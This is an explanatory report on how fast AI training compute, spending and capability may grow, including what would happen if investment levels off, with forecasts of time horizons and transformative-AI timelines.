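Construction has kept up with Nesov's 2026 figure, but training runs have not. The Abilene cluster he describes would have as much computing power as 1.0 million to 1.25 million H100s, and Epoch AI reports that xAI is expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million. OpenAI's training run for Astra used only about a quarter of the compute that Nesov thought a 2026 system could deliver. If OpenAI uses 400,000 chips for its next model, as Jensen Huang expects, it will catch up with the 2026 row of the table.

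The 2028 system would need about 5 gigawatts. Nesov thought 2 gigawatts was more likely that year, with 5-gigawatt sites following between 2029 and 2031. In 2025, Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* projected that Meta's Hyperion data centre, at a little over 1.5 gigawatts, would not come online until late 2029 or 2030. The largest sites have grown quickly since then, and at their recent pace one would reach 5 gigawatts around the end of 2028.

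Money no longer looks like the obstacle for 2028. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* reports that the $278 billion SpaceX plans to invest in 2027 is for its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. That is nearly twice the price of Nesov's 2028 system, and SpaceX would spend it a year earlier. But SpaceX may not carry out the plan in full, and it already rents one of these data centres to Anthropic, so the sum is weak evidence that anyone will build a training system of that size.

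### Slower, but no wall

Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly if spending levels off, because a company that buys the same dollar value of chips every year still adds to its stock. Suppose a company keeps its chips for five years, its spending has grown 70% a year, and price-performance improves 49% a year. Its computing power has therefore grown 2.5-fold a year. If it stops raising its spending, its computing power still grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, and growth settles at 1.5-fold by the fifth. After five years, the company has 12 times as much computing power as when its spending levelled off, compared with about 100 times as much if spending had kept growing at the same rate.

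Better algorithms add to this. According to 80,000 Hours, training compute has been growing about fourfold a year and algorithms have made that compute three times as effective each year, so effective compute has grown 12-fold a year. By the same account, GPT-4 had about 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-2. The table shows how long another increase of that size would take under three assumptions.

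| Assumption | Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a 300,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 2.7-fold a year | 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 5 years |
| Spending is flat, algorithms improve as before | 1.5 times | 3 times | 4.5 times | 8 years |
| Spending is flat, algorithms slow down in proportion to compute | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 18 years |

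The third case may be closer to the truth, because with flat spending researchers could run fewer extra experiments each year.

80,000 Hours reaches similar results by looking at chip supply. It supposes that the makers of chip-making machines cannot expand fast enough, so from 2029 chip production grows only 20% a year while chips become 30% more efficient. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five years, or five to seven if the research workforce also grew more slowly.

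A complete halt would require something worse than flat spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a scenario by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which progress stalls after 2025. Possible causes include a large drop in investment and limited access to computing. In that scenario, the AI systems of 2030 can quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but they are unreliable and need a lot of supervision. The systems of 2026 are already much like this, so progress would have to stop almost immediately for the scenario to come true.

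### How a slowdown changes capability forecasts

The most direct estimate of the delay uses the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, that it completes with a given success rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked how it would respond if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two parts:

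1. The time horizon depends on effective compute.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, and experiments take compute. Each improvement may also make the next one harder to find.

In this model, algorithms eventually improve at a rate proportional to the growth in experimental compute. Time horizons and total research compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. From this Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple rule:

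future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

They tested part of their model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes trained with nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them come mostly from compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, as the rule requires, though the line flattened a little at the top. They do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

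They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own compute projections, in which growth stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. Models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

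In one of the paper's checks, the model includes human researchers, who also improve algorithms. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In another check, if the flattening at the top of the line is real, each further increase in compute would do less, and the delay for week-long tasks would grow from two years to seven.

The paper's dates are already outdated. OpenAI's projections came from September 2025, and the company has since raised its spending plans. Models have also improved faster than the paper's trend. According to 80,000 Hours, time horizons now double every four months instead of every seven. In September 2026 the best models completed tasks of more than 16 hours half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time.

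With these newer figures, the same rule gives a doubling time of about 14 months, up from four, if spending stopped growing now and compute growth fell from fourfold a year to 1.49-fold.

| Milestone | If compute keeps growing fourfold a year | If spending is flat from now on |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | Late 2027 | Mid-2030 |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | Mid-2028 | Mid-2033 |

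The recent speed-up is also evidence against a strict version of the rule. 80,000 Hours attributes it to the new method of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's compute did not grow faster to match. Another new method might speed up progress during a slowdown. Reinforcement learning has less room to produce a similar speed-up again because it is no longer a small part of training.

### Why forecasters focus on the next few years

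Suppose that transformative AI requires an unknown amount of effective compute, equally likely to fall in any of the next ten orders of magnitude. The chance of reaching it in a given year is then proportional to how many orders of magnitude developers cover that year. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, they cover 1.08, so the chance is about 11%. With flat spending, it falls to between 3% and 7%.

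The number of researchers cannot keep multiplying either. Heninger (2025) found in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* that OpenAI's staff had doubled every year. If that continued, the company would employ 32 billion people by 2047.

For both reasons, 80,000 Hours expects AI either to start sustaining its own progress by about 2028 to 2032 or to slow down. Its very rough estimate is a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives in the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else. It says these numbers could shift by 25 percentage points from day to day. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also spreads the later part of its forecast over more years, partly because it expects compute and human labour to grow more slowly.

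The reasoning is sound if compute is the main obstacle to transformative AI, but it may not be. Transformative AI could depend on an idea that researchers are as likely to have in 2040 as in 2028. It could also require years of real-world data or large numbers of robots, which a larger cluster can't supply quickly. The chance of developing transformative AI would then be spread over many more years.

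AI could also speed up its own development before spending levels off. 80,000 Hours thinks that AI systems able to do AI research could achieve three to five years of progress in less than one. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that only compute limits the search for better algorithms. Forecasts that allow for it depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last, can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year range is much larger than the delays in the table above.

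Finally, spending might not level off around 2030. 80,000 Hours puts frontier AI's yearly revenue at about $100 billion and says it has more than tripled every year for over four years. Four more years of tripling would bring it to $8 trillion, enough to pay for far larger clusters than Nesov thought possible. An industry that earned that much would probably already have transformed the economy.

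### Who could still compete?

If record training costs stopped rising, a country or company that could not keep up with them would have a fixed target to save for. But a smaller budget would leave it further behind in time, because effective compute would grow more slowly. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget takes about 11 months to reach the leader's current level of effective compute when effective compute grows 12-fold a year, but more than three years when it grows only twofold. Copying would shorten both delays, as it already does for developers of open-weight models.

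Before any slowdown, rising costs are likely to push out companies that depend on outside money. Heninger extrapolated the growth in capital raised by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through 2025 and found that the three would have received about $780 billion by July 2027, more than 60% of all the venture capital under management in the United States. The companies have since turned to other sources of money, but xAI's decision to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic suggests that even owning one of the world's largest clusters does not guarantee a place at the frontier.

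Specialised cloud companies are also at risk, because they borrow to build data centres and depend on a few customers. Nesov thought a slowdown around 2029 or 2030 could bankrupt many of them, along with some AI developers, and that Google was the most likely of today's leaders to survive. Google makes its own chips and has an older business that is still profitable.

### Did the safety pauses of 2026 reduce spending?

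OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in the summer or autumn of 2026 because of safety incidents, but the largest investors kept spending. Amazon spent about $20 billion more in the third quarter than analysts had expected, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*. Fitzgerald reports that Meta raised the low end of its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion between July and October.

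Only Microsoft lowered its forecast, because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. It spent $45.2 billion in the quarter instead of the $50 billion it had planned, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. It expects to receive that capacity in the first half of 2027.

The pauses were a weak test because they were partial or lasted only weeks, while companies order chips and buildings years in advance. The developers that paused rent most of their computing, and they could use idle training chips to serve customers. A pause of a year or more would be different because it would delay the new models whose revenue is supposed to repay the loans. Some investors might still welcome a milder slowdown. One Wall Street veteran quoted in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) called the current constraints "healthy for the durability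 of the AI boom".
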